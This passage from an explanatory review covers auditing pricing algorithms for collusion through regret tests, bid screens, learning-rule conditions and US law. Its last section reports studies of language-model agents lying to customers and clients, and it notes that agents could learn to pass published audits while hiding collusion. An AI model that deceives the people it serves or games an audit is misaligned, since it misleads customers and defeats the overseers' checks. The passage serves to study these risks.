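5. Add a margin for estimation error, and pass the seller if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target regret.

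The auditor needs the first step because the log shows demand only at the price posted. If the seller posts a price with probability $\pi$ and sees demand $x$, the auditor records $x/\pi$ for that price and zero for all others. Suppose the first seller posts 0.50 in a tenth of the rounds, while its rival charges 0.66. Demand at 0.50 is about 0.44, so the auditor records an average of about 4.4 in those rounds and zero in the rest, which averages 0.44 over all rounds. The estimate for any one round is far off, but the errors cancel out over a long log.

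With $\hat x^t(p)$ for the estimated demand at price $p$ in round $t$, and $c$ for the assumed cost, the gain from replacing $p$ with $q$ is

$$\hat R_{p,q}(c) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^t(p)\big[(q-c)\,\hat x^t(q) - (p-c)\,\hat x^t(p)\big].$$

The auditor can find the best replacement for each price separately. With 19 possible prices, this takes 361 comparisons, instead of checking all of the about $2 \times 10^{24}$ ways to replace the whole list. Searching over costs is also easy, because each gain is linear in the assumed cost.

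Choosing the most favourable cost gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. Hartline and colleagues defend this by comparing it to existing law, since courts cannot see into sellers' minds either. Their method assumes the cost stays the same throughout the log.

An auditor with a copy of the mechanism, such as the 20-agent scheduler, can skip the estimation by rerunning each logged round with other reports. The unknown is then how much the agent values an hour, instead of a seller's cost. Hartline describes this version for auctions, where each alternative bid gives one linear condition on the bidder's value and regret.

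### How much data the audit needs

The margin in the last step depends on how often the seller tries each price. If there are $k$ prices, the highest is $\bar p$, the rarest has probability $\underline\pi$ in every round, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, the margin is

$$\delta = k\bar p\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}.$$

A seller therefore cannot pass by supplying too little data. To shrink the margin to the target $r$, the log needs

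$$T = 2\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}$$

rounds. With ten prices up to 1, a probability of at least 1 per cent for each, a target of 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is about 170 billion rounds. An advertising exchange that ran a million auctions a second would produce this much data in two days. A shop that changed its price once a minute would need more than 300,000 years.

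A seller whose algorithm does not try every price can add random pricing, but this may raise regret. To give each of ten prices a probability of 1 per cent, the seller must post a random price in one round out of ten, which can raise regret by as much as 0.1, ten times the target. Posting a random price in one round out of 100 lowers that maximum to 0.01, but increases the data needed to about 17 trillion rounds.

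Because these are worst-case figures, much less data may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the bound is large and consider the audit more suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

### Prices the seller never tries

The 2024 audit excluded any seller that gave some price a probability of zero. A seller might do this for harmless reasons, such as always charging 2.99 instead of 3.00. The 2025 refinement accepts logs from these sellers but replaces regret with *pessimistic regret*, the highest regret that fits the data. Raising a price never raises demand in the model, so the auditor assumes that demand at an untried price equals demand at the nearest lower price the seller tried, which is the highest it could be. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that the buyer would certainly have bought.

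Suppose the first seller sometimes charges 0.50 and sometimes 0.60, but never 0.55, while its rival charges 0.66. Actual demand at 0.55 would be about 0.39, but the auditor has to assume 0.44, the demand at 0.50. Replacing 0.60 with 0.55 then appears to gain 0.028 per sale opportunity, when the true gain is 0.005. If the price list runs up to 0.95 and the seller never charges more than 0.60, the auditor must also assume that demand at 0.95 equals demand at 0.60. Raising the price to 0.95 then appears to gain 0.12, so even a perfectly competitive seller could fail the test.

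In practice, sellers still have to try a wide range of prices, although they can skip some. Hartline and colleagues prove that any more lenient audit would sometimes pass sellers whose regret never disappears. They also show that if the seller's algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate missing probabilities from how often the seller posted each price in nearby rounds.

### Sellers that look competitive at a higher cost

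The search over costs can hide collusion. If the rival charges 0.66, a price of 0.60 is too high for a seller with a cost of 0.1 but would be best for one with a cost of about 0.26. An auditor who considers both costs plausible will find almost no regret.

Hartline and colleagues tested this with simulated Q-learning sellers in the same market. Each seller's algorithm kept updating its estimate of the value of each of 19 prices, and usually posted the price with the highest estimate. Both sellers gave their algorithms their true costs. In most of 100 simulations of a million rounds each, the algorithms settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The algorithms kept no record of the rival's prices, so they had not learned to threaten each other. Their estimates were inaccurate because Q-learning assumes that the market stays the same, while the rival's learning kept changing it.

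The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the test if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor allowed costs up to 0.3.

This comparison leaves out the margin for error. With 19 prices, random pricing in 1 per cent of rounds and a million rounds of data, the formula gives a margin of about 150, although no seller can earn more than 1 in a round. Including this margin would make every seller in the simulation fail, even a competitive one. The simulation is good evidence that uncertainty about costs can hide high prices, but an auditor could not yet apply the formal guarantee to a log of this size.

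The obvious remedy is to narrow the range of costs, for example by examining invoices or comparable firms. Hartline and colleagues also suggest requiring third-party pricing software to log the cost each seller enters, though a seller could still enter a false one.

### What a pass means

A pass means only that this seller, in this run, had low regret at some cost the auditor considers plausible. A competitive seller can pass even when prices are high, if a rival with high regret lures it into charging more. The rival would fail, so the auditor has to test every seller. If they all have low swap regret at their true costs, the record of play is close to a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. This rules out prices that only the threat of future punishment can sustain.

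Passing the test also does not certify the algorithm. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin before the first round to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the seller runs the competitive one, the log is the same as that of a seller who never considered colluding. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test of logs can reliably estimate the regret of the whole procedure, including the run that did not happen. An auditor therefore has to keep testing new logs, and the 2024 paper leaves open how to do this without fixing the length of the log in advance.

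Sellers can also pass a regret test by ignoring what they know. If the seller in the ten-round log had charged M throughout, it would have earned 30. Replacing M with H would have earned 20 and replacing it with L would have earned 25, so its swap regret would be zero. But a seller that could tell the two kinds of round apart could have earned 45 by charging M in the first five rounds and L in the rest. Customers in the last five rounds would pay M instead of L, and the log would not show that the seller could tell the rounds apart. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that audits of one agent at a time may also miss agents that coordinate only through correlations between their bids.

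A failed test is ambiguous too, because, as Hartline points out, an auditor cannot distinguish a seller that deliberately keeps its price high so that others will follow from one that doesn't know the best price. He regards both as uncompetitive, although only the first might be colluding. Failing both seems reasonable if low-regret algorithms are easy to obtain and a failure leads to a change of software, but a failure would be weak grounds for punishing anyone.

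### Screens for procurement bids

In a procurement auction, firms bid to supply something and the lowest bid wins. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bids in Japanese auctions. Suppose a firm with a cost of 80 keeps winning with bids of 100 while the next-lowest bid is 110. It could bid 105, still win, and earn 25 instead of 20. A competitive firm would probably notice this and raise its bid. In a cartel, the other members may be bidding high on purpose to make sure the chosen firm wins.

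The screens also test for missed profits, but they use different data. The auditor has every firm's bids and knows the auction's rules, so it can calculate what a different bid would have won even if the firm never priced randomly. The screens also allow a firm's cost to change between auctions, whereas the regret audit assumes a fixed cost. However, they test only proportional changes to a firm's bids, while the regret audit tests every possible replacement.

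*Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work, calls such tests "safe" if competitive bidders always pass, even though colluding bidders may pass too. The regret audit is not safe in this sense, because a competitive seller can fail it for lack of data. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) develops another screen, which compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. These firms should be similar if competition decided the result, so it would be suspicious if the contract tended to go to the incumbent or to the firm whose turn it was.

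Firms may learn to pass a test for collusion without changing their conduct. Kawai and Nakabayashi report that after an intervention, firms' bids no longer failed a test for bid-rigging, apparently because the firms kept colluding but hid the evidence. Software agents trained to pass a published regret test could likewise hide collusion by imitating sellers with higher costs.

### Frozen algorithms and pricing wrappers

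An auditor who can query two sellers' algorithms after they have stopped learning can also map how they would respond to every possible pair of prices in the previous round, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) do in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. With 15 prices each, there are 225 pairs, and each leads to exactly one next pair. In one competitive equilibrium of a smaller game with three prices, all nine pairs lead straight to the lowest prices. In a collusive equilibrium, deviations lead first to the lowest prices, as a punishment, and then back to high prices.

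Among 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, three measures of these patterns correlated with a profit-based index of collusion, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.67. An auditor can calculate the measures without cost data, demand estimates or price history. But correlations of this size are better for choosing whom to investigate than for certifying anyone. The measures also miss sellers that would punish a deviation forever, because most of the map then leads to low prices and looks competitive. A regret audit could still detect such sellers while they were charging high prices.

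Auditing logs from real use also avoids the risk that an algorithm behaves differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in the emissions scandal that Hartline and colleagues cite.

A regulator could require sellers to prevent regret instead of testing for it afterwards. Chassang and Ortner propose a "pricing wrapper", a monitoring program that the seller attaches to its pricing algorithm so that the two together have low regret. This restricts sellers less than banning pricing algorithms or requiring learning methods proved not to collude. It would also cover every run in which the wrapper was active, whichever algorithm a secret coin toss had selected. The regulator would have to verify that the seller had not switched the wrapper off or given it a false cost. The regulator would also have to specify the right kind of regret, since a wrapper that limited only external regret would have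 let both sellers in the 2025 construction charge 3.

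## Limiting how agents learn and what they may infer

An auditor who tests logs has to keep testing new ones, because an algorithm that produced a clean log may still produce a bad one. A regulator could instead approve learning rules in advance, allowing only those proven not to sustain high prices when used against one another. Several recent laws take a different approach and restrict what pricing software may use or recommend when it draws on competitors' data.

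### Low external regret allows any price

Economists often study pricing algorithms in a market with two sellers of similar products. If seller $i$ charges $p_i$ and its rival charges $p_j$, seller $i$ serves a share

$$Q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\mu(p_i-p_j)} + e^{\mu(p_i-a+a_0)}}$$

of the customers, where $a$ is the quality of both products, $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ the customers' sensitivity to price. With the usual settings ($a = 2$, $a_0 = 0$, $\mu = 4$ and a cost of 1 per unit), the only Nash equilibrium has both sellers charging about 1.47 and earning 0.223 each per round. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each.

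In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) ran two standard low-regret algorithms in this market for a million rounds, one of them multiplicative weights (also called exponential weights). Both reached the competitive price. Nisan and Zerah also prove that low external regret alone guarantees nothing about prices, so it cannot by itself explain this result.

Their proof uses a simpler market with no costs, no option to buy nothing and $\mu = 1$, where the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in ten rounds out of every eleven and 100 in the eleventh. They always split the customers equally, so each earns an average of 9.09 per round. A seller that switched to a fixed price to undercut 10 would do best at about 8.05, but it would average only 7.14 because it would give up most of its profit from the eleventh round. A seller that switched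 to a fixed price to undercut 100 would do best at about 95.4, but it would average only 8.59 because it would sell almost nothing in the first ten rounds. No fixed price beats 9.09, so neither seller has any external regret.

The same construction works from any starting price, however high, and some algorithms with vanishing external regret will settle into the pattern. These algorithms may be contrived, but a regulator who approved every algorithm with low external regret would approve them too. Checking swap regret would reveal the pattern, because each seller would have earned 5.9 more per round by replacing 10 with 8.05 and 100 with 95.4.

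### Agents that drop losing actions

Nisan and Zerah look for the weakest condition on a learning algorithm that still prevents this. After $t$ rounds, an action $a$ is *δ-empirically dominated* if some other action $a'$ earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of them:

$$\big|\{s \le t : r^s(a) \ge r^s(a')\}\big| \le \delta t,$$

where $r^s(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $s$. With δ = 0.01, a price is dominated after 10,000 rounds if one particular alternative beat it in at least 9,900 of them. An algorithm is *domination-avoiding* if, for any opponents and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that in every long enough run it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of the rounds, on average over its random choices.

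This asks very little of one agent, but it has strong consequences when every agent satisfies it. The table shows what a seller earns per round in the first market if the only possible prices are 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9:

| | Rival charges 1.5 | Rival charges 1.7 | Rival charges 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.5 | 0.234 | 0.316 | 0.374 |
| Seller charges 1.7 | 0.198 | 0.304 | 0.400 |
| Seller charges 1.9 | 0.136 | 0.231 | 0.337 |

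Charging 1.9 earns less than charging 1.7 whatever the rival does, so both sellers eventually stop charging 1.9. Until then, a seller can justify charging 1.7 as the best reply to 1.9. Once 1.9 is rare, charging 1.5 earns more than charging 1.7 in almost every round, so the sellers drop 1.7 too. They end up earning 0.234 each, compared with the 0.337 each would earn if both charged 1.9.

Game theorists call this process iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Nisan and Zerah prove that, in any finite game with any number of agents, the share of rounds in which domination-avoiding agents play the eliminated actions shrinks to zero. They also prove that, in the two-seller market, the process eliminates every price that differs from the competitive price by more than twice the largest gap between neighbouring prices on the list. If prices are a cent apart, the sellers will almost always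 charge within two cents of 1.47.

Many standard algorithms qualify:

- fictitious play, which responds to the frequencies of the opponents' past actions;
- *mean-based* algorithms, which avoid any action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's, including multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate;
- multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time, which is not mean-based;
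- every algorithm with vanishing swap regret, none of which is mean-based.

Low swap regret is enough to meet this condition. An agent that kept playing an action when a different one had done better in nearly every round so far would have gained by switching to the better one. So sellers whose algorithms are built to pass a swap-regret audit of their logs also meet the condition. An agent may also run a separate copy of a qualifying algorithm for each of a finite number of situations, such as weekdays and weekends.

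The guarantee describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without bound. It gives no date by which prices must fall, so no finite test can establish it, and the auditor needs a proof about the algorithm. The price result also assumes two sellers with equal costs and quality, both of them domination-avoiding. If one seller instead always charges 1.9, a domination-avoiding rival learns to charge 1.7, and the first seller earns 0.231, barely less than the 0.234 it would earn if both charged 1.5.

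In other games the theorem may rule out nothing. In the two-agent scheduler game, an agent does best by exaggerating when the other is honest and by being honest when the other exaggerates. Neither strategy is dominated, so agents that avoid dominated strategies could still exaggerate often.

### Q-learning and planning ahead

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues prompted much of this research by simulating Q-learning sellers in the same kind of market. The algorithms were not told to collude and could communicate only through prices. Nisan and Zerah recount that the algorithms' profits were typically about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With the settings above, that is a profit of about 0.30 per round, compared with 0.223 under competition.

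Q-learning keeps a table of values $Q(s, p)$ for charging price $p$ in situation $s$, which in these simulations was the pair of prices from the previous round. After earning a profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the algorithm updates the entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,p) + \eta\,\big[\pi + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. The last term is the algorithm's estimate of the best value it can get from the situation its price has led to.

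Suppose two such sellers both charge 1.9 in the three-price market, and each has learned that after a price cut both will charge 1.5. Cutting to 1.7 would raise a seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.400 for one round and then lower it to 0.234. If $\gamma$ is at least 0.38, the seller prefers to keep charging 1.9. But in every round where both charge 1.9, a seller would have earned more by charging 1.7 if the rival's price stayed the same, so a domination-avoiding agent would have to abandon 1.9.

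Q-learning is not domination-avoiding, which Nisan and Zerah attribute to its foresight. Its memory of past prices is not the reason, since a domination-avoiding algorithm can keep separate copies for every pair of past prices and still qualify. They regard the lack of foresight as the main limitation of their definition, and compare domination-avoiding agents to children who fail the "marshmallow test" of delaying gratification. An algorithm without foresight about its rival can still sustain high prices through error, as the Q-learning sellers in the log-audit simulations did.

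A planning agent can therefore fail the definition for harmless reasons. If an agent in the 20-agent scheduler saves its credits on Monday for a Friday deadline, it gets less computing time on Monday than it could have. Saving then looks like a dominated action if the auditor counts only each round's computing time as payoff. The auditor could count saved credits at their later value, but would then have to decide which future benefits are legitimate, and a seller might count avoiding a price war as one. One possible rule is to count only benefits that would arise even if rivals didn't react, as regret tests do when they hold rivals' prices fixed. The theorem does not cover payoffs that include such future benefits.

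A ban on foresight would also prevent useful cooperation. Nisan and Zerah mention autonomous navigation and network routing as settings where people would want independent agents to learn to cooperate. The theorem gives no assurance about agents that can plan, including language-model agents that reason about later rounds. These agents may compete, but the auditor needs other evidence that they do.

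### Equilibria where information has no value

Regulators have focused on the information firms use to set prices. When the Justice Department announced its settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, it said that competitors "must make independent pricing decisions". Anagnostides and Zheng quote a related 2025 statement from the department that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' non-public, sensitive data.

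Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether learning agents could satisfy a strict version of this principle, under which no agent profits from information about what the others are doing. They define an *information-value-free equilibrium* as a correlated equilibrium $\tau$ in which every agent $i$ has some fixed action $a_i^*$ that would serve it just as well:

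$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\tau}[u_i(a)] \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\tau}[u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})].$$

When one of the two agents that share a scheduler is honest and the other exaggerates, the honest agent gets 2 and the other gets 7. If they take turns exaggerating, each averages 4.5. If one agent kept to this pattern while the other always reported honestly, the always-honest agent would average 4, because it would get 6 whenever the first was honest. If it always exaggerated instead, it would average 3.5. Knowing whose turn it is to exaggerate is therefore worth 0.5 per round (4.5 minus 4), so taking turns is a correlated equilibrium but not an information-value-free one.

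Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free, because agents who play independently have nothing to infer from their own actions. In terms of regret, the definition requires zero swap regret and nonnegative external regret. The seller whose ten-round log had an external regret of −10 would not meet it, because by varying its price it earned 1 more per round than the best fixed price would have.

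With a full payoff table, finding such an equilibrium is easy. For each combination of candidate fixed actions, the conditions are linear, so a computer can solve one linear program per combination and stop when one has a solution. For two agents with 11 reports each, that takes at most 121 programs. A single program would not be enough, because mixing two acceptable equilibria can produce an unacceptable one. In the scheduler example, each turn is a Nash equilibrium by itself, and information is valuable only because the turns alternate.

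### Learning creates information

Agents that learn may be unable to reach these equilibria even when a central computer can find them. Hartline and colleagues explain why with an agent that has three actions and faces an environment with two states:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the environment spends 500 rounds in state 1 and then 500 in state 2, and the agent's algorithm guarantees that it never has any swap regret. (Real algorithms guarantee this only approximately, and the full proof allows for that.) The argument has four steps:

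1. The agent must play action 1 throughout the first 500 rounds and earn 250. Otherwise it would have swap regret if state 1 continued.
2. In state 2, it can play action 1 in at most 250 rounds. After that, its total from action 1 would be negative, and it would have done better to replace that action with action 3.
3. It cannot play action 3 in state 2, because action 2 would have paid 1 instead of 0.
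4. It must therefore play action 2 in at least 250 rounds, so its total is at least 250.

No fixed action would have earned more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds, so information was worth at least 0.25 per round to this agent. The agent received no messages. It responded to a change in its payoffs, which is what a regulator would want a competitive seller to do.

In the full proof, a second learning agent replaces the changing environment. It must be a *smooth learner*, which moves only gradually towards the better of two actions when that action is only slightly better. Multiplicative weights and online gradient ascent are smooth learners, as are the standard modifications that give them low swap regret. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm with no swap regret against a smooth learner, there are games in which the record of play stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free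 equilibrium, however many rounds the agents play.

The proof uses a different game for each number of rounds, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case construction may not be representative. The conflict largely disappears in the standard two-seller market. Algorithms with vanishing swap regret are domination-avoiding, so they end up close to the competitive price, where a seller gains almost nothing by knowing its rival's exact price. The theorem also does not cover algorithms that change abruptly, such as those that guess an equilibrium, test it and switch to another if it fails.

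### The collapse to Nash equilibrium

Anagnostides and Zheng closed most of that gap in September 2026. They studied games with succinct representations, where solving one linear program per combination is impractical because 20 agents with 11 reports each have $11^{20}$ combinations. Finding an information-value-free equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, even if the auditor tolerates an error that stays constant as the game grows. The problem is still PPAD-complete when each agent interacts with at most three others and has a limited number of actions, and also when there are only two agents but each has many possible types. Their exponential lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n)}$ payoff queries for games with $n$ agents applies even if the agents have unlimited computing power and a central coordinator.

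The reason is that the two requirements together can force agents into a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and Zheng illustrate this with two agents that each choose a number between 0 and 1. Agent A chooses $x$ and wants to match agent B's number $y$, while B wants $y$ to match $f(x)$ for some continuous function $f$:

$$u_A = 1-(x-y)^2, \qquad u_B = 1-(y-f(x))^2.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, both choose the same number, and it satisfies $x = f(x)$. Now suppose a mediator recommends correlated numbers. Agent A's best response to a recommendation $x$ is the average of $y$ given that recommendation, so in a correlated equilibrium

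$$x = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x].$$

Without a recommendation, A's best choice is the overall average $\mathbb{E}[y]$. The difference between its two expected payoffs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mathbb{E}[y])^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(y-x)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big) = \operatorname{Var}(x).$$

If information has no value, this variance is zero, so A always receives the same recommendation. $f(x)$ is then constant too, and B always chooses it. No correlation remains, and the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium.

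Suppose $f(0.2) = 0.2$ and $f(0.8) = 0.8$, and the mediator recommends 0.2 to both agents half the time and 0.8 the other half. Agent A gets 1 by obeying and 0.91 by always choosing 0.5. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the recommendations. To remove it, the mediator would have to recommend the same one of the two numbers every time.

The argument still holds with small errors. If A's swap regret and the value of its information are both at most ε, the variance of $x$ is at most 6ε. When $x$ consists of many numbers instead of one, finding a point where $x = f(x)$ is PPAD-complete, so finding the equilibrium is at least as hard.

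A weaker requirement, the information-value-free *coarse* correlated equilibrium, is much easier to meet. It only needs every agent's external regret to be exactly zero. Follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, keeps external regret close to zero from both sides. Agents using it reach an approximate equilibrium of this kind in time polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\epsilon$. For exponentially small errors, Anagnostides and Zheng show that finding such an equilibrium is at least as hard as a problem for which no polynomial-time algorithm has been found in decades.

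These algorithms are also mean-based, and therefore domination-avoiding. A regulator could thus ask for low external regret, no profit from information, and no persistent use of losing actions together. But the algorithms do not guarantee low swap regret, so a seller using one could still fail an audit of its logs.

### What the laws restrict

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, nobody may use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce another person into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability* defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts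 Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that this excludes a firm's own proprietary tool. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data.

New York's law covers only residential rents but restricts more. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. It prohibits anyone from knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by operating such software. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations also breaks the law. The law does not distinguish between public and private data.

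The law took effect in December 2025, but on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked its provision on landlords, leaving the rest in place. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and called its decision a "close call". *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* (Law360) reports that the state's attorney general asked the court in October to reconsider. RealPage opposed the request.

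The Justice Department's settlement binds only RealPage. According to Real Estate News (2025), RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public information to determine rents, stop training its models on active leases, and remove or redesign features that limit price decreases. Its models also may not target areas smaller than a state. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. The department has since proposed a judgment against a property manager in the same case, and its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains the proposal.

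### Do the theorems count against these laws?

Hartline and colleagues argue that rules requiring algorithms to be independent are counterproductive, because an algorithm cannot learn to compete without generating valuable information. Anagnostides and Zheng consider their results a further criticism of such rules. The argument is convincing against a ban on all implicit information exchange. For example, a shop that lowers its price whenever a rival does is profiting from information about the rival, and its customers benefit.

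The argument is less convincing against the laws as written. Hartline and colleagues cite California and New York as examples of regulators "completely banning algorithms", but California allows even shared pricing algorithms if there is no conspiracy or coercion, and New York restricts only rent software that pools landlords' data. Neither law stops a seller from learning from its own sales, the kind of learning the theorems concern. A vendor that collects data from competing landlords and sends each a recommendation is closer to the mediator in a correlated equilibrium, and removing the mediator does not stop the landlords' own algorithms from learning.

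Supporters of the laws also have practical arguments. An analysis for the California Assembly warns that algorithmic price-fixing is more efficient than the older kind and harder to detect or prove in court. According to Multifamily Dive, New York's attorney general argues that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than they could in a competitive market. Rules about data are also relatively easy to audit, because an auditor with access to the software and its training data can check whether the inputs include rivals' private leases without estimating costs or computing an equilibrium.

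Such a check would miss sellers like those in Calvano's simulations. If each ran its own Q-learning algorithm and saw only public prices, both could charge well above the competitive price without pooling data or making an agreement.

Hartline and colleagues would rather judge algorithms by their results. They suggest statistical tests on data from real use, and legal protection for algorithms that pass. They also favour closer scrutiny of shared vendors, common price recommendations and data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information. These make up much of what the New York law and the RealPage settlement target.

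## Testing language-model agents for deception and collusion

Guarantees about learning rules do not cover language-model agents that plan ahead, and no solver can check every message such agents might write. An auditor can still test their behaviour by inventing a situation, giving the agents goals, and counting lies or signs of collusion. Because the test assigns the goals, the auditor doesn't have to infer payoffs from logs. The auditor also knows the relevant facts in advance and can compare free-text messages with them.

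The remedy for a lie depends on whether it benefited the agent that told it. If the rules rewarded the lie, the operator can change them. If the agent gained nothing, better rules may not help, and the agent's owner may need a different model or prompt.

### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to please an audience makes it less truthful. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts about news stories. For each product, a model wrote two pitches from the same description. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 customers, compared the pitches and explained each choice. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a version called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' explanations.

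Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Comparisons won after training | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
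| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The training could reward lies, because the audience never saw the sources. But the table doesn't show that lying won over the audience. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Accuracy fell most clearly in Qwen's posts, where the number of false ones rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. In sales, the number of inaccurate pitches changed by only three or four in 1,024 for each model.

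El and Zou's summary lists a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The gain in sales seems real, since people in 520 of 925 comparisons preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback. False messages increased even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

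### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that changed their written instructions instead of their weights. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only what the bidders told it, and an auditor, which could see the profiles. After one session, an agent reviewed the session, rewrote its instructions and bid again.

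These rules reward any lie that the client believes, since nobody checks claims or penalises lies. Yet the six models often lied even when it did not help them win. Without any instruction about deception, they made false claims in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions but won at most 10 per cent. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they lied more, but their results did not clearly improve.

After the agents rewrote their instructions, they won 20 to 48 per cent of sessions and made false claims in 90 to 98 per cent. They had lied so often from the start that the slight increase in lying cannot explain much of the improvement. The agents may have learned to lie more convincingly, or just to write better bids.

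Ying and colleagues conclude that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations than honest ones. With two of the models, agents whose instructions were developed with encouragement to deceive won every contract in nine new scenarios, while Qwen's honesty-guided agent won 67 per cent. But the honesty-guided agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that had rewritten their instructions without guidance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how truthful bidders would do, and a client that could check references might choose differently.

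### Separating lies from ignorance

KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, helps distinguish lies from honest mistakes by using 112 customer-service cases based on written policies. In 64 cases, the customer is entitled to what they ask for, such as a refund to their card. In the other 48, the agent should refuse, and these cases test whether the agent and the judge recognise a justified refusal.

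The model first answers a neutral question about whether a customer is entitled to what they request. It then talks to a simulated customer. In one version, its private instructions give a business reason to prefer refusal but don't mention lying. In another, they tell it to refuse and give a false explanation. The deception rate includes only cases where the customer is entitled to the request and the model confirmed this beforehand.

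Across 18 models, the average deception rate was about 24 per cent with only the business incentive and 69 per cent with the instruction to lie. Under the incentive alone, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 lied once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the conversations. When customers were distrustful, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9 per cent of conversations under the incentive and 88 per cent under the instruction. Testing a model with only one kind of prompt could therefore give a misleading estimate of how readily it lies.

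A successful lie served the company's stated interest, but many lies failed. Distrustful customers detected 72 per cent of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, and only 18 per cent of the lies succeeded. Trusting customers detected 32 per cent, and 58 per cent succeeded. The models lied in about 38 per cent of conversations with both kinds of customer. They weren't told how trusting the customer was, so this doesn't show that they would lie just as often if they knew a lie was likely to fail.

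An auditor should measure both how often an agent lies and how often its lies succeed. After researchers fine-tuned models on conversations graded for deception, the models did not clearly lie more often when they had an incentive to lie. But in control conversations, where they had no reason to lie, their lies succeeded more often.

### A simulated year of business

KnownLieBench gives agents a direct reason to mislead someone. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) instead studied what agents wrote while running competing businesses. In each of 20 simulated years, usually four agents ran vending machines at the same location. Each agent started with $500 and was scored on its own profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion.

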